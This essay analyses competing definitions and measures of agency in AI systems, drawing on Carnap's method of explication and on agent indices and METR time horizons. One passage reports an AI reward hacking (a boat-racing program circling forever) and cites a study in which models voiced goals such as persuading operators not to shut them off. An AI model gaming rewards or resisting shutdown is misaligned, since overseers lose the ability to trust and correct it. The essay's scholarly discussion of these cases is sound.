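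Under this rule, a zero input makes the score zero, as in multiplication, but otherwise the rule behaves like addition. A camera that only watches a power station gets 0, however important the power station is. A program with comprehensive control over a simulated world gets 3, as does a robot that can make only minor changes to a real room. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call such judgments heuristics and accept that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

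The flight program doesn't fit any of the three environments. Its environment isn't mediated, because it buys the ticket without a person in between, or physical, because it doesn't handle any tangible object. Many agents that companies now sell act this way, through websites and other programs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude a 3, reasoning that it acts mainly through people but can sometimes act more directly through software.

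Generality and goal complexity both seem to involve intelligence, which Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to keep separate from agency. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, they propose three dimensions of agency as a starting point. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is the extent to which it proceeds on reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking its user. Goal persistence is the extent to which it keeps pursuing a goal after its first attempts fail.

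Rigidity is the unusual criterion, since others who study agency give more credit for flexibility. A program that always tests code the same way, whatever the task requires, ranks high on rigidity. Dung, by contrast, even requires a highly autonomous system to rely mainly on what it has learned. A rigid program and an adaptable one could therefore swap ranks depending on whose criteria a rater used. Persistence also seems hard to separate completely from intelligence, since finding another way round an obstacle takes some ability.

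Safin and Balta describe two office systems. One updates database records and sends formal notices, but only when an employee triggers each step. The other continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but can't alter any official record. Safin and Balta treat agency as what a system can perceive and affect, so on their account the first system has more agency, even though it acts less independently.

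Suppose that both systems run on the same model and have equal preference rigidity and goal persistence. The legislation monitor operates more independently, so it has more agency on Boddy and Joseph's dimensions, which reverses Safin and Balta's ranking. The two pairs of authors could still agree about everything each system does. Safin and Balta, like Feng and colleagues, count independence as autonomy, which they treat as separate from agency, and they too would rank the monitor higher on autonomy.

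Bent sets minimum requirements before grading any system, which adds another source of conflict. To count as an agent, a system must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way, pursue goals through several planned steps, and maintain some representation of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots don't meet these requirements, but a standard robotic vacuum cleaner does. Bent rates the vacuum cleaner as intermediate on autonomy and on temporal coherence, which is the ability to operate consistently over time with the help of memory. Bent rates it lowest on learning, because it can't improve through experience.

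ChatGPT-3.5 would presumably fail Bent's requirements, at least without tools or a lasting memory. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a full profile, in which it scores higher than AlphaGo on three of the four dimensions. They allow that some of their examples may be only "proto-agents". Even with that caveat, a reader of both papers could conclude that a chatbot is less of an agent than a vacuum cleaner but has more of most agentic properties than AlphaGo.

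Even a single scale can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) scores each system from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, once while it works on a user's task and once while it is idle. Apple's Siri averages 1.71 when working, above ChatGPT's 1.57. But when idle, ChatGPT averages 0.86 and Siri 0.29, mostly because ChatGPT can run scheduled research overnight.

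These scores are weak evidence about the products. Presgraves, an independent researcher, assigned them all and relied on documentation for every system except the top-scoring one, which Presgraves had built. But the scores show how coarse levels can produce a ranking. At work, Siri outranks ChatGPT in the strict sense, because the two tie on six dimensions and Siri has one more point on the seventh, for how it perceives and uses its surroundings. Finer scores would probably break some of those ties in ChatGPT's favour, and then neither would outrank the other.

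### How a degree becomes a yes or no

People who compile a list of agents have to include or exclude each system, even if agency comes in degrees. Casper and colleagues chose the 67 systems in their index partly by comparing candidates to ChatGPT-4o.

That method works for any system that outranks ChatGPT-4o on all four characteristics. It is less clear how to classify a system that ranks higher on some and lower on others. A customer-service program that could only issue refunds, for example, would act more directly than ChatGPT-4o but need much more detailed instructions. Casper and colleagues mention that many supposedly agentic customer-service systems failed to qualify, but they don't explain how they weighed one characteristic against another.

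They excluded other systems for reasons that have little to do with the degree of agency. The excluded systems included unnamed programs from research papers, software frameworks for building agents, and products that appeared after 31 December 2024. They also left out systems that couldn't do a diverse range of tasks, such as programs that only propose fixes for reported faults in code. In a last step, they could include systems at their discretion, which they did only for systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3.

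The next edition included 30 of 95 candidates, as of the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues required every product to meet all four of their agency criteria. For autonomy, they required at least the second of Feng and colleagues' five levels, at which the user and the agent plan and carry out the work together.

Some of the other 65 candidates were excluded for reasons other than a lack of agency. A product also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and capable of general-purpose tasks. It also needed a sign of wider importance, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. GitHub Copilot was excluded because it only helps with code, while Claude Code was included because it can do other work by writing programs. In the first edition, by contrast, 50 of the 67 systems specialised in software engineering or computer use. IBM's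 watsonx was excluded from the first edition and included in the second, but this doesn't show that a product had become more agentic, because the rules and IBM's product range had both changed.

Setting a minimum on every criterion also combines scores, and works like taking the smallest score in the invented example. Only the coding agent would qualify with a cutoff of 0.5 on each characteristic, while the factory robot would also qualify if the cutoff applied to the average. Separate minimums are useful because nobody has to decide how much independence makes up for an inability to change anything, since no amount does. Their disadvantage is that a system that narrowly misses one cutoff is excluded, however far it exceeds the others.

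Regulators would face the same choice. Boddy and Joseph suggest legal ceilings on agency and insurance premiums that rise with it. Regulators could set a separate ceiling for each dimension without an overall score, but an insurer has to quote one price, so it would need to weight the dimensions and combine them. Developers would then have most reason to reduce the dimension with the largest weight.

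A single entry can also cover systems with very different degrees of agency. Staufer and colleagues place Claude Code between the first and fourth levels of autonomy, depending on whether it is in planning mode or automatically approves its own actions. A chat product may be at the lowest level in ordinary conversation and reach the highest during a long research task. For products that let customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. This suits a catalogue of products for sale, but the agent a particular office runs may be much less agentic.

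Staufer and colleagues sometimes treat one dimension of agency as the total. They call browser agents and deployed business agents "the most agentic" because these reach the highest level of autonomy. By their own criteria, a general chat product that can do many more kinds of work might be ahead on generality, and then neither kind of system would rank above the other overall.

### What anyone can measure

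There is no accepted way to produce the four scores. The closest thing to a standard measure for long tasks is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take such a person two hours, though the model itself might need ten minutes for each.

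METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, a horizon of 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and didn't regard the figures it published in June as robust, so the horizon can no longer distinguish well between the strongest models. The horizon is also based on a success rate of one half, which is far below what most people would accept before leaving a system to work alone for two days.

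Even a precise time horizon wouldn't measure planning. Checking 500 invoices against 500 orders might take a clerk two days, but a program could do the checks in any order. Choosing a chess move might take one minute and require looking ten moves ahead. A long horizon also reflects knowledge, accuracy and skill with tools. To isolate planning, a researcher could compare a system's performance on two tasks that take people equally long, one in which early choices restrict later ones and one in which they don't. A system that did much worse on the first kind would have a weakness that the time horizon doesn't show.

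Boddy and Joseph make a broader version of this criticism, saying that tests of AI agents, including METR's work on long tasks, confuse intelligence with agency. That is fair on their definition, since how long a system persists need not depend on how intelligent it is. The criticism carries less weight against Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who define goal complexity partly by what a system can do and suggest the length of its plans, compared with human effort, as a proxy. Presgraves objects instead that the time horizon measures how much a system can do once it is told to act, not whether it would act without being told. None of the 2023 characteristics requires a system to start by itself, so this limitation matters only to someone who thinks agency requires that.

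For goal-directedness, there are several formal measures, but they don't measure the same thing, and researchers have tested them mostly on small problems. Boddy and Joseph propose a different method for their own three dimensions. A researcher would record a model's internal activity during tasks that show, say, high and low persistence, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart. The classifier picks out a direction in the model's internal numbers, and software could then turn persistence up or down while the model runs:

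new activity = old activity + α × direction

The researcher would set the scale so that α = 1 shifts the reading of a second classifier by one standard deviation. Chen and colleagues used a similar technique in 2024 to read and change a model's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. Boddy and Joseph haven't yet tested whether the technique works for agency. It would also miss part of what Chan and colleagues care about, because adding an approval button to the flight program changes nothing inside the model and so would not change any of the three readings.

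Underspecification has no accepted measure because there is no standard way to count the instructions a tester takes away. "Fly to Lisbon by Thursday" could count as one instruction or two, and a single sentence about the traveller's bad back might settle more choices than a page about airlines. The score would also depend on the task, since a program that books flights from one line of text might need several pages of instructions to plan a wedding.

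Directness looks easier to measure, because a tester can count the points at which a person has to approve something. For the related notion of efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a more ambitious measure called empowerment, which is how far a system's actions can influence what it will later perceive. But a program that sent a thousand letters and never received an answer would have low empowerment even if the letters changed a great deal in the world, because its actions would have had very little effect on its own inputs.

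Counting approvals is also an imperfect measure, because some steps matter much more than others. Staufer and colleagues found that browser agents ask for approval only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. If the flight program takes 40 steps and stops for approval only before the payment, 97.5% of its steps are free of human intervention, but the traveller still decides whether to spend the money.

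## Why the definition stops at algorithmic systems

A tester could count a manager's approvals of an employee's purchases as easily as the flight program's requests for permission. But under the 2023 characterisation that count would not measure the employee's agency, because Chan and colleagues limit their account to algorithmic systems and write that it "is not meant to define agency for humans or arbitrary entities". Whether this limit is a weakness depends on what kind of definition they are giving.

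### A definition made for a purpose

Some definitions can be false. A chemist who defines gold as the element with 79 protons in its nucleus is reporting a discovery about gold, and a lexicographer who defines "cool" has to match how people use the word. A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning without any commitment to earlier use. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) uses "raimex" to mean a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, and this definition cannot be wrong about what raimexes are.

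Chan and colleagues chose "agency" rather than a made-up word because of what people already associate with it, in particular that an agent is not fully under someone else's control. Their definition is therefore closer to what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called *explication*, which keeps some central uses of a word and stipulates the rest. The aim is to find what the logician Alan Ross Anderson called a "good thing to mean" by the word in a particular context.

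Set theory has a standard example. Mathematicians need ordered pairs, in which ⟨2, 5⟩ differs from ⟨5, 2⟩, and they define them by

⟨x, y⟩ = {{x}, {x, y}}

This definition works because two such sets are equal exactly when their first components match and their second components match. It also makes x a member of a member of ⟨x, y⟩, which nobody had in mind when speaking of pairs. Mathematicians can ignore this because it never interferes with how they use pairs. Likewise, an odd result about agency would count against Chan and colleagues' definition only if it interfered with what they wanted the word for.

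In 1950, Carnap described explication as "transforming a given more or less inexact concept into an exact one" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, no explication is the only correct one, and the same concept can have several for different purposes. Carnap did propose four tests for judging them: similarity, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

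Similarity requires the new concept to keep many of the old one's intended uses, but allows large departures. Biologists, for example, stopped counting whales as fish, contrary to ordinary usage, because this suited their research better. The 2023 characterisation keeps the everyday idea that an agent affects outcomes and the economists' idea of a delegate. It drops the condition that an agent acts for reasons, which most philosophers of action treat as essential. This omission is acceptable in a tool for comparing products, but would be a serious fault in an account of what those philosophers discuss.

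Carnap observed that scientific concepts often start as categories ("warm"), become comparisons ("warmer than") and end as quantities ("25 degrees"). Chan and colleagues turn "agent" from a category into a comparison, though only for some pairs of systems, and nobody has made it a quantity. But for exactness, Carnap required only that the new concept be more precise than the old one. "More agentic" meets that requirement because we can now check whether it applies when someone removes the flight program's approval step.

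Fruitfulness probably matters most here. For Carnap, a concept is fruitful if researchers can use it to state general laws or connect one theory with another. Chan and colleagues hope that measures of agency would help researchers find out when agency causes or accompanies harm, and they suggest some possible links. They connect goal-directedness in particular with reward hacking, as when a program learned to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners by driving in circles forever without completing the course. They also cite an experiment by Perez and colleagues in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off, though they warn that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

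Both examples concern one characteristic or one method of training. If goal-directedness predicts reward hacking, and directness predicts how quickly the damage spreads, researchers can report both findings without the word "agency". The word would be more useful if the characteristics together predicted something that they didn't predict separately. The phrase "especially in combination" suggests that they do, but the 2023 paper doesn't test this.

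Simplicity is only a tiebreaker between definitions that do equally well on the other tests. Four characteristics are simpler than Dung's five dimensions or Chai and Railton's seven capacities, but not by enough to matter.

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated precisely. This reply works poorly for agency. Whether a language model has beliefs and intentions may be a hard question, but the difficulty doesn't seem to come from careless wording, and ranking products doesn't answer it. Chan and colleagues are better off admitting that they changed the subject, since they never promised to settle that question.

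Carnap's method also allows a definition with a limited domain. The logician Alfred Tarski explicated "true" as it applies to sentences, but not as it applies to friends or causes. This is an imperfect precedent for leaving people out of a definition of agency, because nobody has to choose between a true sentence and a true friend for the same job, while the traveller may well have to choose between a human travel agent and the flight program.

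### The stated reasons, and three reconstructed ones

Chan and colleagues observe that people define agency from many perspectives, which often causes confusion and disagreement, and say they will use the word in a "narrow sense". They also set aside consciousness and the moral agency of machines. These remarks explain why they wanted a modest definition, but not why they limited it to algorithmic systems. They cite the variety of perspectives as their reason for avoiding a yes-or-no definition, but a graded definition could still cover people. Leaving out consciousness doesn't require that limit either, since Dung also leaves it out and covers every kind of being.

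The other reasons for the limit are inferences that fit the 2023 paper, but Chan and colleagues don't state them as reasons for leaving people out.

One reconstructed reason is that the characteristics describe things people make. Underspecification involves a goal "provided by operators or designers", and long-term planning is something a system is "designed/trained" to do. Nobody designed people, and a nurse's training has little in common with adjusting a network's numbers until its errors shrink. This reason is weak by itself because the wording is easy to change, as Dung did with planning.

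The paper's purpose gives a better reason. Chan and colleagues want to anticipate harms from systems that someone builds and releases, and some of their proposals make sense only for such systems. They suggest, for example, that society might ban systems above an agreed threshold of agency from areas such as energy, the military, finance, health care and criminal justice. Nobody would bar a surgeon from a hospital for needing few instructions and planning far ahead, since hospitals look for such people and can license, supervise and dismiss them. Still, this purpose explains only why the definition has to cover algorithmic systems, and a definition that covers them could also apply to people.

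A third possible reason is that a definition limited to machines avoids ranking people by their agency, whereas Dung's general account does rank them. One of his dimensions of agency is efficacy, which a being has if it affects the world "without someone else's mediation or intervention". Dung says that paraplegic people have no less agency on this account, because they can directly affect their surroundings in many other ways, but that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes to communicate, do have diminished agency. He still counts them as agents, with high values on every other dimension.

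His rule for comparing beings makes the result starker. Suppose two sisters have the same goals, independence, foresight and ability to reflect, and one develops locked-in syndrome. By his rule, the other sister now has more agency, because the sick sister has no advantage on another dimension that could leave the two unranked.

Dung could reply that he is describing a loss the sick sister would recognise herself. The description also helps explain the value of an eye-tracking computer that lets her send emails without a nurse. The phrase "diminished agency" may still sound like a judgment about her moral standing, but nothing Dung says implies that she matters less. When he discusses the view that agency can give a being moral status, he connects that view with goals, planning and reflection, not with efficacy.

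Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by not rating people. Directness of impact would not measure a person's power. The sick sister would score close to zero because other people have to carry out almost everything she decides. So would a head of government, who can send an army to war but acts almost entirely by speaking and signing documents.

### Where the wording fits and where it breaks

The head of government is one example of what happens when the characteristics are applied beyond algorithmic systems. The table applies them word for word to five other cases. The team in the last row is four clerks who use a language model to handle refund requests.

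| Case | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent employed by a firm | Fits: his manager sets a sales target and leaves the method to him | Breaks: he is human, so a human is involved in everything he does | Fits: he acts as if someone had trained him to meet the target | Odd: the firm trained him to use its booking system, but he could already plan |
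| Honeybee | Odd: a beekeeper can have a goal for it that it knows nothing about | Fits: no human comes between the bee and the flower | Fits: it acts as if someone had designed it to collect nectar | Breaks: nobody designed or trained it |
| River | Breaks: nobody gives it a goal | Odd: a flood is as direct as anything can be | Odd: it acts as if someone had designed it to reach the sea | Breaks: it makes no decisions or predictions |
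| Company | Fits: its owners want profit and leave the method to managers | Odd: close to zero, because employees carry out most of what it does | Fits: profit is a quantifiable objective | Fits: its founders set up a board and budgets so that decisions build on one another |
| Clerks with a model | Fits: the firm asks for fair refunds and leaves the details to them | Unclear: the clerks may be part of the system or the humans who intervene | Fits if the firm sets a number, such as complaints per month | Odd: developers trained the model, but the firm organised the clerks |

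The travel agent's score for directness depends on the word "human". If it means "another human", the definition fits him well, and his directness is high when nobody checks his bookings. Dung makes this change when he writes "someone else". But the new wording measures independence from others, whereas Chan and colleagues want to know how far events have moved out of human control. Suppose a company replaces its clerks with software that makes the same decisions. Under the 2023 wording, the company's directness rises sharply. If the definition mentioned only outsiders, its directness would stay the same, because neither the clerks nor the software were outsiders. The word "human" is therefore much harder to replace than "designed/trained", and it is the best support in the wording itself for limiting the definition to machines.

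The honeybee's result is odd because the goal is the beekeeper's. If he puts his hives in an orchard so that the bees will pollinate the trees, they accomplish his goal without instructions, which would put them very high on underspecification, even though they are only collecting food. The goal an operator gives a software system can also differ from the one the system seems to pursue, but engineers at least try to make them match.

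If goal-directedness only means behaving as if one had a goal, a river could qualify. When engineers dam it, the water rises until it flows down another way, much as a goal-directed system takes a new route when someone blocks the old one. A follower of Dennett would exclude the river because we can predict its course at least as well from gravity as from a goal. Chan and colleagues don't need that argument, since a river isn't an algorithmic system. Anyone who extended their account to everything would have to add a minimum requirement, as Dung does.

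Companies are harder to exclude. Three of the four characteristics fit them almost as well as they fit software. People also design companies, governments regulate them, and they can do great harm, so a definition meant to anticipate harms from things people build could reasonably include them. The best reason for leaving them out may be that Chan and colleagues want companies to answer for what their systems do, and a single ranking of both would put the principal and the agent on the same list.

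The clerks make it hard to say where the system ends. Suppose the model drafts 100 decisions a day, the clerks check 90 of them and the other 10 go out unchecked. A human intervenes in 90 of the 100 cases if the system is only the software, but no human outside the system intervenes in any of them if it includes the clerks. Chan and colleagues would presumably treat the clerks as humans in the loop, which gives a usable answer. But if the firm then dismisses the clerks one at a time, a department with a software tool gradually turns into an algorithmic system, and there is no particular day on which the definition begins to apply. Chan and colleagues want people to notice exactly this kind of gradual handover.

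### One word in two senses

Chan and colleagues apply the word "agency" to people as well as to algorithmic systems. They warn about "giving up our agency" to machines, and they describe rules that keep a human in the loop for lethal autonomous weapons as a way to ensure that "all agency rests with human controllers".

Neither phrase makes sense if "agency" has only its narrow meaning. The definition doesn't cover people, so they have no agency in that sense to give up. A weapon that must wait for human approval has less directness of impact, but it may still choose its own route and plan its approach, so by the 2023 characterisation it still has some agency.

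One could read the warning as a claim about two separate changes. When the traveller stops approving payments, the program gains agency in the narrow sense, and she loses some control over her own affairs, which is agency in the ordinary sense. This reading is reasonable, but either change can happen without the other. If an engineer installs a program to open and close a valve that nobody had ever attended to, the program gains agency and no person loses any. The traveller could also lose some control because her bank blocked her card, without any machine becoming more agentic. Chan and colleagues therefore have to show in each case that the program's added agency takes some away from a person.

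Carnap's work on confirmation shows what can go wrong when a word has two senses. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis likely, but also if it only makes it more likely than before. A test that raises the probability of a rare disease from 1% to 10% confirms the diagnosis in only the second sense, since the patient probably doesn't have the disease. Some plausible principles about confirmation seemed to imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap showed that this absurd result came from combining principles that hold for different senses of the word.

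An argument about agency can fail in the same way. Suppose someone argues that the flight program has agency, that anyone with agency must answer for what they do, and that the program must therefore answer for buying the wrong ticket. The first premise is true in the narrow sense of "agency", and the second is plausible for adult humans in the ordinary sense, but no single sense makes both true.

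Facal reports that the organisers of the IVADO symposium in May 2026 worried about this kind of "conceptual slippage". The computer scientist Audrey Durand, one of the speakers, pointed out that researchers have long talked about "training" models without implying that machines learn as people do. So a word can have two senses without doing much harm. But Durand thought human-centred language had become more problematic as AI systems became more sophisticated, because people assume that systems that behave alike are alike in deeper ways. "Agency" is probably riskier than "training", since much more in law and morality depends on who is an agent.

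Both senses can appear in a single article. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) discusses networks of programs that could order tests or adjust a patient's medication. It begins with the standard philosophical definition of agency, then recommends "agentic" as a more flexible word for AI systems. It also reports that complex cases and rare diseases might still require "human agency". A hospital manager could take this to mean that a doctor must form her own judgment, or only that she must click a button before the order goes through.

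Limiting the definition to algorithmic systems creates another problem, which would remain even if everyone used the word carefully. The traveller can't ask whether the travel agent or the flight program has more agency, although both would do the same job for the same principal. This is awkward because the account takes its intuition from principal-agent theory, whose agents were people. Chan and colleagues can reply that she doesn't need an overall ranking, since she can ask which of the two needs fewer instructions and which will spend her money without checking with her. But she would then be comparing a person with a machine on something very like underspecification and directness, which already goes beyond the definition.

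Researchers studying the effects of automation have the same problem. If a firm replaces the travel agent with the program, only the program has an agency score, so researchers can't compare the two. They can report how much agency the program has, but not whether the traveller is delegating more than she did before.

### What the remedies would cost

In *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?*, Chalmers distinguishes improving a concept while keeping its old word from giving the new concept a different word. Chan and colleagues kept the old word. A completely new word would make it much harder to argue from a program's agency to its responsibility. It would also lose the connection with principal-agent theory and the challenge to the belief that developers have full control. Companies would still sell products as "agents", and their customers might never learn of the better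 word researchers used.

A partly new word such as OpenAI's "agenticness" is easier to adopt than an entirely new one, but it keeps the old word's associations. Wissuchek and Zschech, who use it, report that researchers increasingly prefer "agentic" to "agent" because "agent" is so ambiguous. But they build their own account of agenticness partly from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, and they make one of these, normativity, much weaker. The original condition requires that outcomes matter to the agent itself, whereas theirs requires only that goals guide behaviour. Large language models therefore meet it even though users supply the goals.

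The new forms can also become ambiguous. Ranisch and Salloch use "AI agent" for a single system that performs specific tasks and "agentic AI" for a coordinated network of them. In their usage, the flight program would be an agent but not agentic AI, no matter how much agency it had under the 2023 characterisation.

Adding a qualifier is the simplest remedy. Chan and colleagues could have written that people give up human agency as algorithmic agency increases, which would have shown that they were talking about two things. "Artificial agency" is less clear, because "artificial" can describe a real instance of something, as in artificial light, or an imitation, as in an artificial flower. Dung uses the phrase for ordinary agency in an artificial system, so readers who know his work could misunderstand a writer who used it in the narrow sense. Writers also tend to drop qualifiers after the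 first page, and a qualifier doesn't help the traveller compare the program with a person.

Only a general account allows that comparison. Such an account doesn't have to claim to describe the true nature of agency. Dung defends his account as useful, and leaves open whether it is useful because it describes something real or whether usefulness is all we should ask of it. But before people can use a general account for software, they have to agree on how it applies to bees, rivers and companies. They would also have to accept rankings of human beings.

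Splitting the definition into a general core and a special part for machines might reduce that drawback. The core could contain underspecification, goal-directedness and long-term planning, reworded to leave out designers and training. Directness of impact would stay in the special part and still refer to humans. The traveller could then compare the travel agent and the program on the three shared characteristics, and a regulator could still ask how far the program operates without human intervention. The two sisters would rank equally, because locked-in syndrome affects only directness of impact. But someone whose dementia had made it hard to plan would still rank lower than she did before, and the core would need a minimum requirement to exclude the river.
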